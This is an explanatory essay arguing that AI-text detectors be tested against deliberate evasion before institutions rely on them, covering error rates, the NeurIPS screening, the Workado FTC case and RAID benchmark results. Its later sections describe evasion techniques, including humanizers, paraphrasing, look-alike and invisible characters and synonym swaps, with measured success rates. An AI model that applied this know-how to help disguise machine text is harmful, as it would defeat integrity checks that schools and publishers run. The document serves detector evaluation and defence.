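# Testing AI-text detectors against deliberate evasion before they are deployed

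## How AI-text detectors work and how their errors are counted

An AI-text detector is software that scores how likely it is that a language model wrote a passage. A language model is a program, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers were building detectors before most people had seen any machine-written text. GLTR, an early and much-copied tool, dates from 2019. Demand became widespread when ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released its own detector early in 2023 and withdrew it that July because its accuracy was too low.

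Schools, conferences and publishers now run commercial detectors on submitted work, and some submitters rewrite machine-written text to evade detection. Researchers call a test on text altered this way an adversarial evaluation. To interpret the results, it helps to know what a detector measures and the two kinds of error it can make.

### From a score to a verdict

A detector takes in a sequence of tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models work with, and returns a single number. Someone picks a threshold, and the software flags every text that scores at or above it as machine-written, as Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) describe in *RAID*, a shared test set of more than six million machine-written texts. The choice of threshold affects whose writing is flagged.

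More than one party may set the thresholds that determine the result. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, published an unusually detailed account of how it screened 969 submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a view. Its rules allowed authors to use AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The organisers used Pangram, a commercial detector that splits a document into windows of 250 to 350 words, gives each window a probability of containing AI-generated text, and flags those above 0.75. A paper's score is the percentage of its windows that Pangram flags. The organisers then set their own cut-offs for this score, so the outcome depended on both Pangram's threshold and theirs.

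The share of submissions with high scores also depended on the length of the windows. With the default setting, 42.7% of submissions scored 90% or more. The organisers worried that a few machine-written sentences could cause a whole 300-word window to be labelled machine-written, so they ran Pangram again on the same submissions with windows of about 100 words, and the figure fell to 12.7%. But shorter windows also gave fewer machine-written papers a high score. When the organisers tested ten position papers generated with ChatGPT, all ten scored at least 90% with the default windows, seven did with 100-word windows, and none did with 50-word windows.

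### What the score measures

The most direct way to build a detector is to collect human and machine texts, label them, and train a classifier to tell them apart. Some classifiers use simple features such as the frequency of word pairs. Others adapt an existing language model to output a label instead of next-token probabilities (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *AdaDetectGPT*). RoBERTa, an open model released in 2019, is a common starting point. Such a classifier learns whatever distinguishes the human and machine texts in its training data, which may be the habits of one particular generator. Dugan and colleagues tested a RoBERTa classifier trained on text from GPT-2, also a 2019 model. With the threshold set to flag 5% of human texts, it caught 96.3% of GPT-2's output and 33.8% of GPT-4's. The developers of RADAR, another classifier, trained it alongside a paraphrasing model that was learning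 to evade it, which kept the training examples hard. RADAR caught 76.0% of GPT-4's output in the same test.

Detectors based on word probabilities can work without labelled examples. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text, so software can run a passage through a model and record how probable each token was. Machine-written text tends to contain tokens that models rate as probable, because a model chose them according to such probabilities, while people more often choose less probable ones. GLTR uses the tokens' average log-probability and each token's rank among the model's possible next tokens, from most to least probable.

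A closely related measure is perplexity. A perplexity of 9 means that each token was, on average, as hard for the model to predict as a choice among nine equally likely tokens. In Dugan and colleagues' data, human texts had a mean perplexity of 9.09 under the open model LLaMA 7B, against 3.39 for ChatGPT's texts and 5.01 for GPT-4's. But texts from MPT-30B, an open model without chat training, averaged 14.0, so a detector that relied on perplexity alone would tend to rank them as more likely to be human-written than the human texts.

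Subject matter causes trouble as well. After "The capital of France is", nearly everybody writes "Paris", and a model rates the word as close to certain whoever typed it. Fast-DetectGPT deals with this by comparing the actual tokens with what the model would have expected at the same points:

score = (log-probability of the actual tokens − average log-probability of tokens drawn from the model) ÷ standard deviation

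Suppose the actual tokens of a passage have a total log-probability of −330, while tokens drawn from the model at the same points would average −300, with a standard deviation of 10. The score is −3, which means the writer's choices were much less predictable than the model's own, and a person probably made them. A passage written by the model itself would usually score near zero. DetectGPT, the older method, compared the passage with many slightly reworded versions of it, which meant running the model many times; Fast-DetectGPT calculates its score directly from the probabilities. Zhou and colleagues add a function, learned from example texts, that transforms the log-probabilities before the comparison, so there is no sharp distinction between statistical and trained detectors. If the suspected generator is a closed product, nobody outside the company can read its probabilities, so the detector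 has to use an open model as a stand-in.

Binoculars uses two language models to reduce the effect of a text's subject matter on its score. It divides the text's log-perplexity under one model by a measure of how improbable one model's predictions are under the other on the same passage. An unusual topic raises both numbers, so much of its effect cancels. A low ratio suggests machine text, so the sign must be reversed for a higher score to mean "machine". Of the 12 detectors that Dugan and colleagues tested, Binoculars performed best at low false-positive rates. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 99.6% of ChatGPT's texts but only 45.2% of MPT-30B's.

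GPTZero, Originality, Pangram and Turnitin sell detection as a service. The customer submits a text and gets back a score, often with the suspect passages marked. Vendors tend to publish some performance figures but keep their models private. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), an audit of leading detectors, notes that accuracy claims are hard to verify when they rest on proprietary data and methods. Outsiders can still submit texts of known origin and count the detector's mistakes.

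In watermarking, the generator adds a hidden statistical pattern to its text, and a matching detector looks for that pattern. This works only if whoever runs the generator cooperates.

### Counting the errors

A detector can wrongly flag a text that a person wrote or pass one that a machine wrote. In a hypothetical example, a detector gives 100 texts of each kind a score from 0 to 1.

| Score | Human texts in this band | Machine texts in this band | FPR with the threshold at the bottom of the band | TPR with the threshold at the bottom of the band |
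|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 1 | 50 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.7 to just under 0.9 | 4 | 25 | 5% | 75% |
| 0.5 to just under 0.7 | 10 | 13 | 15% | 88% |
| 0.3 to just under 0.5 | 25 | 8 | 40% | 96% |
| 0 to just under 0.3 | 60 | 4 | 100% | 100% |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly flags. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine-written texts that it correctly flags. With the threshold at 0.9, this detector wrongly flags one in 100 human-written texts and misses half of the machine-written ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 catches 25 more of every 100 machine-written texts, but wrongly flags four more of every 100 human-written ones. Lowering it further to 0.5 catches only 13 more machine-written texts and wrongly flags ten more human-written ones. Changing the threshold reduces one type of error only by increasing the other,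 so reducing both requires a better detector.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the TPR on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis, with one point for every possible threshold. A good detector's curve rises steeply near the left edge, while guessing gives a straight diagonal. The area under the curve, the AUROC, is the chance that a random machine-written text scores higher than a random human one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The table contains 10,000 possible pairs of one human and one machine text. If a pair in the same band counts as half, the machine text scores higher in 9,270 of them, which gives an AUROC of about 0.93. Yet the same detector misses half the machine texts at a 1% FPR, so a high AUROC can mislead anyone who plans to act on individual flags.

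People who plan to act on flags usually fix the FPR first, then measure the TPR at that threshold. Dugan and colleagues set each detector's threshold to give an FPR of 5%, because mislabelling a human writer is harmful. No threshold they tested brought the FPR of ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, below 16.9%. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes a stricter "policy cap", under which an institution chooses a maximum FPR, say 0.5%, and compares detectors at that level. Zhou and colleagues instead fix the share of machine texts that the detector may miss. Their theory predicts how a model's own text will score, but not how human text will.

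Even a low FPR can lead to many false accusations. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in August 2023, noting that an FPR of 1% on the 75,000 papers it had submitted the year before could have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers. The chance that a flagged student is innocent also depends on the share of essays that are machine-written, and it can be much higher than the FPR. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 essays are machine-written, and a university uses the detector in the table with a threshold of 0.7, where the FPR is 5%. The detector flags 75 machine essays and 45 human ones, so three in eight of the flagged students did nothing wrong.

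The false positive rate (FPR) also depends on whose writing the testers used. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) cites a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. A test that old is weak evidence about today's products, but it is a good reason to ask whose writing was used to measure any quoted FPR. To check for false flags on writing like its own submissions, NeurIPS ran Pangram on 159 papers from a similar conference held before ChatGPT came out, and all scored below 50%. This is reassuring, but with only 159 papers, a true FPR of nearly 2% could still produce no false flags by chance.

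### Who uses detectors in 2026, and what happens to people they flag

Education is the most familiar setting for AI-text detectors. *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* (Constantin, 2026) describes teachers using detection software and a market of apps that promise students a way around it. Goldbach, who spent a decade building plagiarism-detection tools, notes that a university hearing can examine the source and date of a copied paragraph, but a detector's score comes with neither. A student can still be accused on the score alone, and the university may then lose in court when it tries to defend the decision. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports on a student in Houston who received an F over suspected AI use and won on appeal.

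NeurIPS rejected 178 of its 969 position papers without review and normally allowed no appeal. For 77 of them, a detector score of at least 90% was enough. Another 79 scored at least 80% and had something else against them, such as an author with another rejected submission. The remaining 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had either declared that they used no AI or made no declaration. A further 123 papers scored between 80% and 90%, and their authors had until June 15 to produce a version history showing that the substance came before the AI edits and that humans had checked the result afterwards. The organisers acknowledged that they were putting the burden of proof on authors.

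Some publishers and agents have also acted on suspected AI use. *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (Friedman, 2026) recounts how a literary agent dropped a novelist after a UK publisher ran the manuscript through Pangram. The novelist produced 11 drafts, character notes and plotting plans, but the suspicion remained. The Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Publishers* (2026) notes that publishers have already cancelled several books for apparently containing AI-generated text. In journalism, *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Pangram has been credited with exposing AI use at *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. But in *Publishers rely on trust, not tech, to ensure books aren't AI-generated* (McGrath, 2026), some Canadian publishers say they have to rely on trust, and the editorial director of Coach House Books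 calls the existing tools unreliable. Friedman disagrees, and thinks most such complaints rest on misinformation or on tools that are a year or two out of date.

Less is publicly known about how online platforms use detectors in moderation. eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, a software vendor's blog post from August 2026, lists Substack and Quora among Pangram's named customers and attributes most of that year's complaints about the product to newsletter writers on Substack. The customer list doesn't show what either platform does with a post that gets a high score.

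Pangram advises more caution than some of its customers exercise. Its *Myths and Misconceptions about AI Detection* compares a detector to a metal detector, whose alarm doesn't lead to an immediate arrest, and suggests that a teacher talk to the student and look through the document's revision history. That history is weaker evidence than it used to be. Friedman points out that a writer can give an AI system genuine notes and drafts and have it finish the book, so real drafts don't rule out heavy AI use. Constantin describes "autotypers", which type a finished essay into a document over several hours, with typos and deletions, to make it look as if a person wrote it there. An honest student's real revision history may therefore not convince a teacher who knows that such tools exist.

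## The argument for testing detectors against evasion before they are used

A school or publisher that buys a detector usually knows how it performs on text that nobody tried to disguise. Zhou, He and Sun (2024), in *Navigating the Shadows*, argue that researchers should look for weaknesses before anyone deploys a detector, because some users already alter machine-written essays to get them past the software. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

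1. Some of the people whose writing an institution screens have a motive to alter it and a cheap way to do so.
2. A detector's accuracy on clean text, meaning text scored as it was written, does not predict its accuracy on altered text.
3. Machine-written texts that the detector misses leave no trace, so using the detector does not reveal the failure.
4. The harm falls on people who cannot easily contest a score.

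If all this is true, an institution that relies on an untested detector exposes other people to a risk it can't see. The evidence for the premises is uneven, and the last one needs some restating to be true.

### Motive and cheap means

When a high detector score can lead to a penalty, students have a reason to lower it. Moorhouse and Jia (2026), in *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy*, write that many institutions now treat detector scores as evidence in misconduct procedures, and that some universities set explicit thresholds for disciplinary action. Students who know the threshold can aim for a score below it. Moorhouse and Jia, who teach English at the City University of Hong Kong, describe online sellers who provide a student's score from the university's own detection tool for a few dollars. Some students pay for several rounds and edit the essay each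 time until the score looks safe. Nobody knows how big this market is, but based on the number of sellers and conversations with students, Moorhouse and Jia think the practice is becoming common.

Humanizers rewrite machine-written text so that detectors don't flag it, which saves students from editing it themselves. The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes many TikTok and YouTube videos that promote humanizers to high school and college students. Premium tools that scan an essay and rewrite the suspicious passages cost $10 to $20 a month. Some companies sell both detectors and tools for evading them. Honest students buy these tools too, because they have heard that detectors sometimes flag legitimate work. So a text altered to lower its detector score may originally have been written by a person.

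Besides charging a subscription fee, humanizers can introduce errors. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) compared texts with their rewrites by 11 commercial humanizers and checked whether numbers, dates, names and quoted wording survived. Every tool changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most of the changes were to quoted wording, often just a sample phrase or a rhetorical question, but 10 of the 11 tools also altered a number or a name in at least a fifth of the relevant documents. A careful writer would have to recheck every figure, losing some of the time the tool saved, but the errors matter less to a student who never meant to read the essay closely.

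Most writers probably do not try to evade detectors. In one large study that The Star cites, about 9% of students admitted to outright cheating, while surveys find that about two-thirds use AI regularly for schoolwork. People tend to under-report their own cheating, but those who cheat and then disguise it are still likely to be a minority. The argument for testing only requires that some of them exist, and they include the people the institution bought the detector to catch.

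### Accuracy on clean text and on altered text

The best commercial detectors now do very well on undisguised text. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality on human writing, on text that models wrote from prompts of a few words, and on text in which models imitated a particular author. The Decoder reports that none of the three missed more than 0.7% of the text written from short prompts. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, all written before ChatGPT came out, and Originality flagged 19. Detection rates dropped sharply on the imitations, although nobody had edited them.

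Humanizers can do more damage. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They had a Google model write three new versions of each, ranging from a polish of the original to a new abstract based on the article. They scored the originals and the new versions with Pangram and GPTZero at a threshold of 0.5, ran them all through one commercial humanizer, and scored them again.

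| Date of the original abstracts | Detector | Machine versions missed before humanizing | Machine versions missed after humanizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015 | Pangram | 19.4% | 98.5% |
| 2013–2015 | GPTZero | 44.2% | 96.0% |
| 2023–2025 | Pangram | 13.5% | 96.6% |
| 2023–2025 | GPTZero | 38.4% | 96.1% |

Before the text was humanized, Pangram missed less than half as many machine-written versions as GPTZero. Afterwards both missed nearly everything, and Pangram was very slightly worse. A university that had picked Pangram for its results on clean text would have gained nothing against this humanizer. The experiment used abstracts rather than student essays and only one humanizer at one setting, so the 96% is not an estimate of what happens in a classroom.

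Zhou, He and Sun found something similar with two older systems, a RoBERTa classifier and a retrieval system, which compares a passage with a store of texts that the language model has already produced. On unaltered professional writing, the classifier scored 99.0 and the retrieval system 97.8 on F1, a measure out of 100 that combines the share of machine texts caught with the share of flags that are right. Zhou, He and Sun then altered the machine texts in 12 ways. On average, the alterations succeeded against the classifier 41% of the time and against the retrieval system 12.5% of the time, a gap that could not have been predicted from the scores on unaltered text.

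In a clean test, the machine-written texts are unaltered, so a detector only has to recognise the model's usual patterns. Someone trying to evade it can choose which version to submit, and will choose one without those patterns. In Karr and colleagues' data, texts with more long words and more academic vocabulary tended to get higher scores, and the humanizer reduced both kinds of wording. Karr and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove how the humanizer works, since its makers keep the method private.

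A good detector can still catch altered text. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested detectors on humanized reviews of scientific papers. The open-source detectors classified every humanized review as human, but Pangram still flagged 92.8% of those that broke a rule against any use of a language model. It also flagged 65.6% of humanized reviews that a person had written and a model had only polished, so it could be used to enforce a total ban but not a rule that allows polishing. The same change to a text can also affect detectors very differently. Dugan and colleagues found one change that lowered Originality's catch rate from 85.0% to 9.3% and GPTZero's by only 0.3 percentage points.

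Pangram missed about 97% of humanized text in one experiment and about 7% in another, after doing reasonably well on the unaltered text in both. The second premise is right if it means that accuracy on unaltered text does not settle whether a detector can withstand evasion. But some detectors still work on rewritten text, and a buyer who assumed that they all fail would reject those too.

Evasion tests are worth running even though, as some people object, their results go out of date quickly. New models and humanizers keep appearing, and Dugan and colleagues accept that any collection of generated text becomes obsolete unless someone keeps adding to it. Results on clean text age for the same reason, yet institutions rely on them. A new humanizer can make a pass out of date, but a detector that failed against a cheap tool last term will keep failing against it until the vendor changes something.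 A buyer who finds an old failure can therefore ask the vendor what has changed since.

### OpenAI's classifier and the Workado case

Two well-known but quite different episodes show what can happen when a detector reaches the public without adequate evidence that it works. Only one involved an exaggerated claim.

OpenAI released its classifier on January 31, 2023. The launch announcement, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), reported that on a deliberately difficult set of English texts, the classifier caught 26% of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. It also warned that people could edit machine-written text to evade the classifier, and that nobody should use the result as the main basis for a decision. OpenAI withdrew the tool on July 20 that year.

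The classifier's error rates were too high for most uses. If a teacher had run it on 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by a model, and the error rates had been the same as on OpenAI's test set, it would have flagged 26 machine-written essays and 81 human ones. About three-quarters of the accused students would have been innocent. Ordinary essays may have been easier to classify than the test set, but the announcement gave no figures for them or for edited text. A teacher who read the warning therefore knew that evasion was possible, but not how often it worked. OpenAI had tested the classifier and described the results honestly, but released it anyway to find out whether such an imperfect tool was useful to anyone.

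Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, claimed more than the evidence supported. From November 2022 to June 2024, it advertised that its detector could tell human from machine text with about 98% accuracy. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, took action in 2025. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had neither built nor trained its product's model, and had not tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

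Workado took its 98.3% figure from the students' results on academic text, but promoted the detector mainly for marketing copy and other plain writing. The students had also published results for non-academic text, on the same public website as the model. On that text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it detected 53.2% of the machine-written texts.

When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it gave 53% as the product's accuracy rate and compared it to a coin toss, but the complaint gives 53.2% as the true-positive rate. A coin toss would also flag half of all human texts, and the model's overall accuracy of 74.5% suggests that it flagged fewer.

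The commissioners voted 3–0 for the final order, which the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit dates to August 28, 2025. The FTC explained that Workado may not advertise how well a detector works unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and that it must keep that evidence. The evidence must also be recent enough, since the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) lists "timeliness" as a requirement alongside quantity and quality. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities* takes this to mean that the company must test again each time it repeats a claim. Workado did not formally admit wrongdoing.

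Workado's model failed on ordinary writing of a kind it had not seen in training, not on text altered to evade detection, and a simple test on marketing copy would have exposed this. The case is still relevant to evasion because the mistake was to apply an accuracy figure measured on one kind of text to another. A vendor who quotes accuracy on unaltered text to a university whose students use humanizers is doing much the same. However, the order binds only Workado and concerns what the company may advertise. It does not require buyers to ask how a detector performs on altered text.

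Workado must also post a description of the evidence behind any new claim. If that evidence comes from tests against evasion, a detailed account of what fooled the detector can help others fool it. For example, Krishna and colleagues showed in 2023 that a paraphrasing model could get machine-written text past most detectors, and *DAMAGE* (2025), a paper on detecting humanized text, credits this finding with setting off an explosion of humanizer tools. It's hard to know how much the finding contributed, because ChatGPT had just created millions of potential customers for these tools, and someone would probably have tried paraphrasing anyway.

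Defenders learn from published attacks too. In Pappas (2024), *Detecting Machine-Generated Text*, Liam Dugan says Originality contacted the RAID team soon after they released their data, and used it to find and fix weaknesses it had not known about. Cheats can find a working humanizer through a TikTok video, while a university has no comparable way to learn which humanizers defeat its detector. The objection also applies only to publishing instructions for evasion. A tester can report how many altered texts evaded the detector without explaining how to alter one, or can share the details only with the vendor and the buyer.

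### How misses look from inside an institution

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 essays, a model wrote 100 and people wrote 900. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate wrongly flags 9 of the human essays. It catches 90% of the machine-written essays if nobody has altered them, but 10% if someone has altered them to evade detection.

| Who evades | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Machine-written essays missed |
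|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90 | 9 | 91% | 10 |
| Half of the 100 | 50 | 9 | 85% | 50 |
| All of the 100 | 10 | 9 | 53% | 90 |

When all 100 evade, a flag is hardly better than a guess, but this is an extreme assumption. When half of them evade, the detector catches 45 of the 50 unaltered essays and 5 of the 50 altered ones, and 85% of its flags are still right. When only ten evade, 90% of its flags are right. Because most writers do not evade, flags are unlikely to become meaningless. But this should not reassure someone who bought the detector to catch cheating, because it misses half of the machine-written essays when half of the writers evade.

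The effect of evasion also depends on the share of essays that are machine-written, and it reduces the reliability of flags most where few people use AI. Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026) reports that half of the student work that Turnitin's tools assessed showed at least some evidence of AI writing, which is a much looser category than a machine-written essay. But suppose a model wrote 500 of the 1,000 essays and all 500 students evaded the detector. The detector would make 50 correct flags and 5 false ones, so 91% of its flags would be right, the same as if 100 students had used a model and none had evaded. If only 20 of the 1,000 essays were machine-written and all 20 students evaded, it would make 2 correct flags and about 10 false ones.

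Turnitin's figure also has the limitation described in the third premise. It comes from a detector, so it cannot include whatever the detector missed. The same is true of any institution's own records. In the example, a dean would see 99 flags if nobody evaded and 19 if everybody did. The dean might well conclude from the drop that students had stopped using AI, and that could be right. If a model had written only 10 of the essays and nobody had evaded, the detector would make 9 correct flags and about 10 false ones, which is also 19. Investigating every flag wouldn't distinguish this case from evasion, since about half the flags would be correct in both. The two cases differ only in the unflagged essays, which would include 1 machine-written essay if students had used AI less and 90 if they had evaded the detector.

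False accusations are easier to notice than missed AI text, because people who are wrongly accused have every reason to complain, while students whose humanized essays go undetected have no reason to report them. An institution can therefore use a detector for years, hear only about its false positives, and never learn how much it misses. Subscription renewals are also weak evidence that a detector works. The Markup (2025), in an investigation with CalMatters, obtained Turnitin purchase orders from about 60 California colleges and found colleges that renewed year after year despite the cost and the faulty technology.

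A university could look for misses by having experienced users of language models read a random sample of unflagged essays, though this takes a lot of work. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) gave 300 articles to five such users, who had no special training in detection. Their majority verdict was wrong about one article, even though the set included paraphrased and humanized text. In the example, a sample of 100 unflagged essays would contain about nine machine-written ones if everybody evaded and about one if nobody did. The readers in the study were judging models from early 2025 or before, and might do worse now. The university would also have acted on a term's worth of scores before the audit found a problem. The third premise holds for an institution that just switches the detector on, which is a good reason to check it first.

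Developers often answer criticism by pointing out that a detector is only one signal among several. OpenAI advised treating detectors this way in 2023, and Karr and colleagues also want any flag considered together with drafts, revision history, declared AI use and the writer's own account of the work. This sensible advice protects people who are wrongly flagged. But if a review starts only when the detector flags a text, the other evidence doesn't help catch AI text that the detector misses, because nobody looks at the drafts behind an essay that passed.

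Anyone who combines several signals also has to know how much weight to give each one. In the example, a detector that nobody evades flags 90% of machine-written essays and 1% of human ones, so a flag is 90 times as likely for a machine-written essay. The odds that a model wrote a given essay are 1 to 9 before the flag, and multiplying by 90 raises them to 10 to 1. If everybody evades, a flag is only 10 times as likely for a machine-written essay, and the odds rise only to 10 to 9. Evasion reduces the value of an unflagged result even more. About 1% of unflagged essays are machine-written when nobody evades and about 9% when everybody does, compared with 10% of all essays. A committee that doesn't know how its detector performs on altered text cannot tell which of these calculations applies.

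Several signals can also fail together. The Star describes an app that combines a humanizer with an autotyper, which lets a buyer target both the detector's score and the document's revision history. Expert reading seems to resist evasion better, but few institutions could afford five readers for every essay.

### Who bears the harm

In each row of the table, nine honest students are falsely flagged, so evasion by other people does not increase the number. This complicates the fourth premise, because innocent people are harmed by what institutions do when they don't know about the failure that a test against evasion would reveal, not directly by the failure itself.

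If a detector hasn't been tested against evasion, its users may trust its flags too much. A committee that believes 91% of flags are right will treat an accused student very differently from one that believes 53% are, and the correct figure would be 53% if every cheat tried to evade detection. Teachers who start to suspect that cheats are getting through are also likely to lower the threshold. That would flag more honest students and might catch few additional evaders, because the evaders' essays could score far below any reasonable threshold.

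Evasion also changes which users of AI get caught. When half of the 100 evade, the detector catches one in ten of them and nine in ten of the rest. Karr and colleagues found a similar pattern with real detectors. When a model had only polished an author's own abstract, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%, depending on the period. After humanizing, fewer than 4% of all machine versions were still flagged. They conclude that honest AI-assisted editing carries a higher risk of punishment than deliberate evasion.

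"Honest" may be generous here, because the model was told to improve the prose and make it sound more human. That goes well beyond correcting grammar, and many universities would not allow it. Karr and colleagues acknowledge that local rules determine whether such help is permitted. But a student who believes that polishing is allowed has no reason to hide it, so they are much easier to catch than one who knows that submitting a chatbot's essay is forbidden.

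Some people do contest a score successfully, like the student in Houston who won on appeal, but this is difficult because neither the score nor a revision history proves who wrote the text. Moorhouse and Jia add that universities often fail to explain to students, and sometimes to instructors, what role the score plays in a decision. A student can hardly dispute evidence without knowing how much it counted. The fourth premise therefore holds in a narrower form. Where a score can lead to a penalty, an institution's ignorance about evasion mostly harms people who did not evade.

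Dugan and colleagues go further in the ethics statement of *RAID*, where they oppose the use of detectors "in any sort of disciplinary or punitive context". They argue that accusing someone can do serious harm even when the detector is right, and that false positives remain an unsolved problem, especially for people writing in a second language. The next sentence of the statement is softer, discouraging such use "until better evaluation standards are widely adopted", which makes the position sound more like a moratorium than a permanent ban.

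This difference affects the case for testing. If better standards would make punishment acceptable, tests like *RAID* are the way to reach those standards. If no score should ever lead to a penalty, passing a test doesn't change that, because testing can reduce mistaken accusations but can't give the accused anything to examine or rebut. There are good arguments for this second view. Moorhouse and Jia also lean toward it, and think the universities that have banned or disabled their detectors may be right.

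*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* takes the opposite approach and treats punishment as something to regulate through a policy cap on false positives. Pangram was the only tool in that study to meet a cap of 0.5% without losing accuracy. At that rate, the detector would still falsely flag four or five of the 900 honest students in the example. A defender of this approach can reply that a university without a detector will still suspect students and will have to rely on teachers' impressions, whose error rate nobody has measured.

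Institutions now punish people over detector scores, as NeurIPS did this year. Both those who want to regulate this practice and those who want to end it have reason to test detectors against evasion. Those who want to regulate it need to know more than whether a detector meets a false-positive limit, since it can do so and still miss nearly every altered text. For those who want to end it, tests provide some of the best evidence. Karr and colleagues measured how easily a humanizer defeated two leading detectors, and concluded from this that a score alone should never count as proof of misconduct.

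## Which changes to the text a test includes, and how much damage it allows

Karr and colleagues altered their abstracts only by running them through a single humanizer. A broader test needs a list of changes and a rule for how much a change may damage a text before the result stops counting as evasion. Both choices can move a detector's results by tens of percentage points. Detectors also fail on plenty of unaltered text, and a test that doesn't separate these failures from the ones attacks cause will overstate the effect of the attacks.

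### Unfamiliar text and deliberate evasion

A detector may miss a text because someone rewrote it to evade detection, or because the detector's developers never trained it on that generator or kind of writing. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) measured both effects on scientific abstracts, using a version of Pangram that the company has since replaced. Pangram caught 96.0% of ordinary machine-written abstracts, but only 27.0% after strategic rewriting. In another experiment, run soon after OpenAI released GPT 5.4 and with no attempt at evasion, Pangram flagged only 34% of that model's abstracts as even partly AI-written, although it was close to perfect on older models.

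A teacher who receives an essay can't tell whether it came from a new model or was rewritten to evade detection, but the two cases call for different responses. A vendor can collect text from a new model and retrain the detector. Retraining against a rewriting method helps only until its users switch to another.

Unfamiliar text also leads to false accusations. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes a detector with a strong AUROC on subjects missing from its training data, but at a usable threshold it confidently labelled most human writing on those subjects as machine-written. Tests on familiar text don't reveal this problem. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), fine-tuned classifiers had AUROCs of at least 0.994 on text like their training data, but all did worse on other kinds of text.

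Dugan and colleagues designed *RAID* so that testers can measure the two effects separately. They collected up to about 2,000 human documents in each of eight genres, including news, recipes, poetry and film reviews, and had 11 models write a counterpart to each one from its title. The models either picked the most probable next token every time or drew one at random according to the probabilities. With open models, they could also add a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to appear again, giving up to four decoding strategies per model. They then made 11 altered versions of every text and tested 12 detectors, aiming for a 5% false-positive rate in each genre. The results are out of date because the generators are from 2023 or earlier, but the design is still a good one to follow.

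Even on unaltered text, RADAR caught only 0.4% of film reviews written by ChatGPT, though it caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's news articles. RADAR gives high scores to film reviews written by people, so keeping false flags at 5% required a threshold of 0.997 for reviews, compared with 0.022 for news.

Dugan and colleagues found that a repetition penalty can lower detection by up to 38 percentage points, and some of their more detailed results show larger drops. When open models without chat training drew their tokens at random, Binoculars caught 72.4% of the output without the penalty and 0.6% with it. People use the penalty to make text less repetitive, but someone could also use it to evade a detector, and the text would be the same. A test should therefore include such settings whatever the writer's motive, and report them separately from changes made to a finished text.

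Each altered text in *RAID* has an unaltered counterpart from the same model, genre and decoding strategy, so a tester can work out how much of a detector's failure comes from the attack. Binoculars missed 20.4% of the machine-written texts before synonym swaps and 56.5% after, so the swaps account for 36.1 points. A tester with only the altered texts would have attributed the full 56.5% to the swaps.

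### What each kind of change does to a detector

*RAID* tests 11 attacks available to someone who knows nothing about the detector and gets one try. They range from using British spellings or dropping "a" and "the" to paraphrasing the full text. The table gives the percentage of machine-written texts that five detectors caught before and after some of these attacks, at a 5% false-positive rate on unaltered human text.

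| Detector | Unaltered | Look-alike characters | Invisible characters | Misspellings | Synonyms | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 79.6 | 37.7 | 99.1 | 78.0 | 43.5 | 80.3 |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 | 56.7 | 21.3 | 99.9 | 39.5 | 79.4 | 72.9 |
| RADAR | 70.9 | 59.3 | 82.2 | 69.5 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| GPTZero | 66.5 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 65.1 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| Originality | 85.0 | 9.3 | 4.9 | 78.6 | 96.5 | 96.7 |

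**Characters.** A word with a look-alike letter reads normally to a person, but the software receives a different string of characters and splits it into unusual tokens. A language model assigns those tokens low probabilities, so detectors based on word probabilities rate the text as less likely to be machine-written. Trained classifiers can also fail, because their training data may not have included such characters, and it's hard to predict whether their scores will rise or fall.

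Originality missed most of the text after this attack, while GPTZero's score barely changed. GPTZero scored 66.2% under this attack and each of three other changes to characters or spacing, so it probably cleaned the text before scoring it. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) reports that cleaning largely neutralises changes of this kind but does little against synonyms and paraphrases.

Binoculars reacts to invisible characters regardless of who wrote the text. Adding them to AI text appeared to improve its result from 79.6% to 99.1%, but when *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) made the same kind of change to human writing, Binoculars flagged 62% of it at a threshold that had previously flagged 1%.

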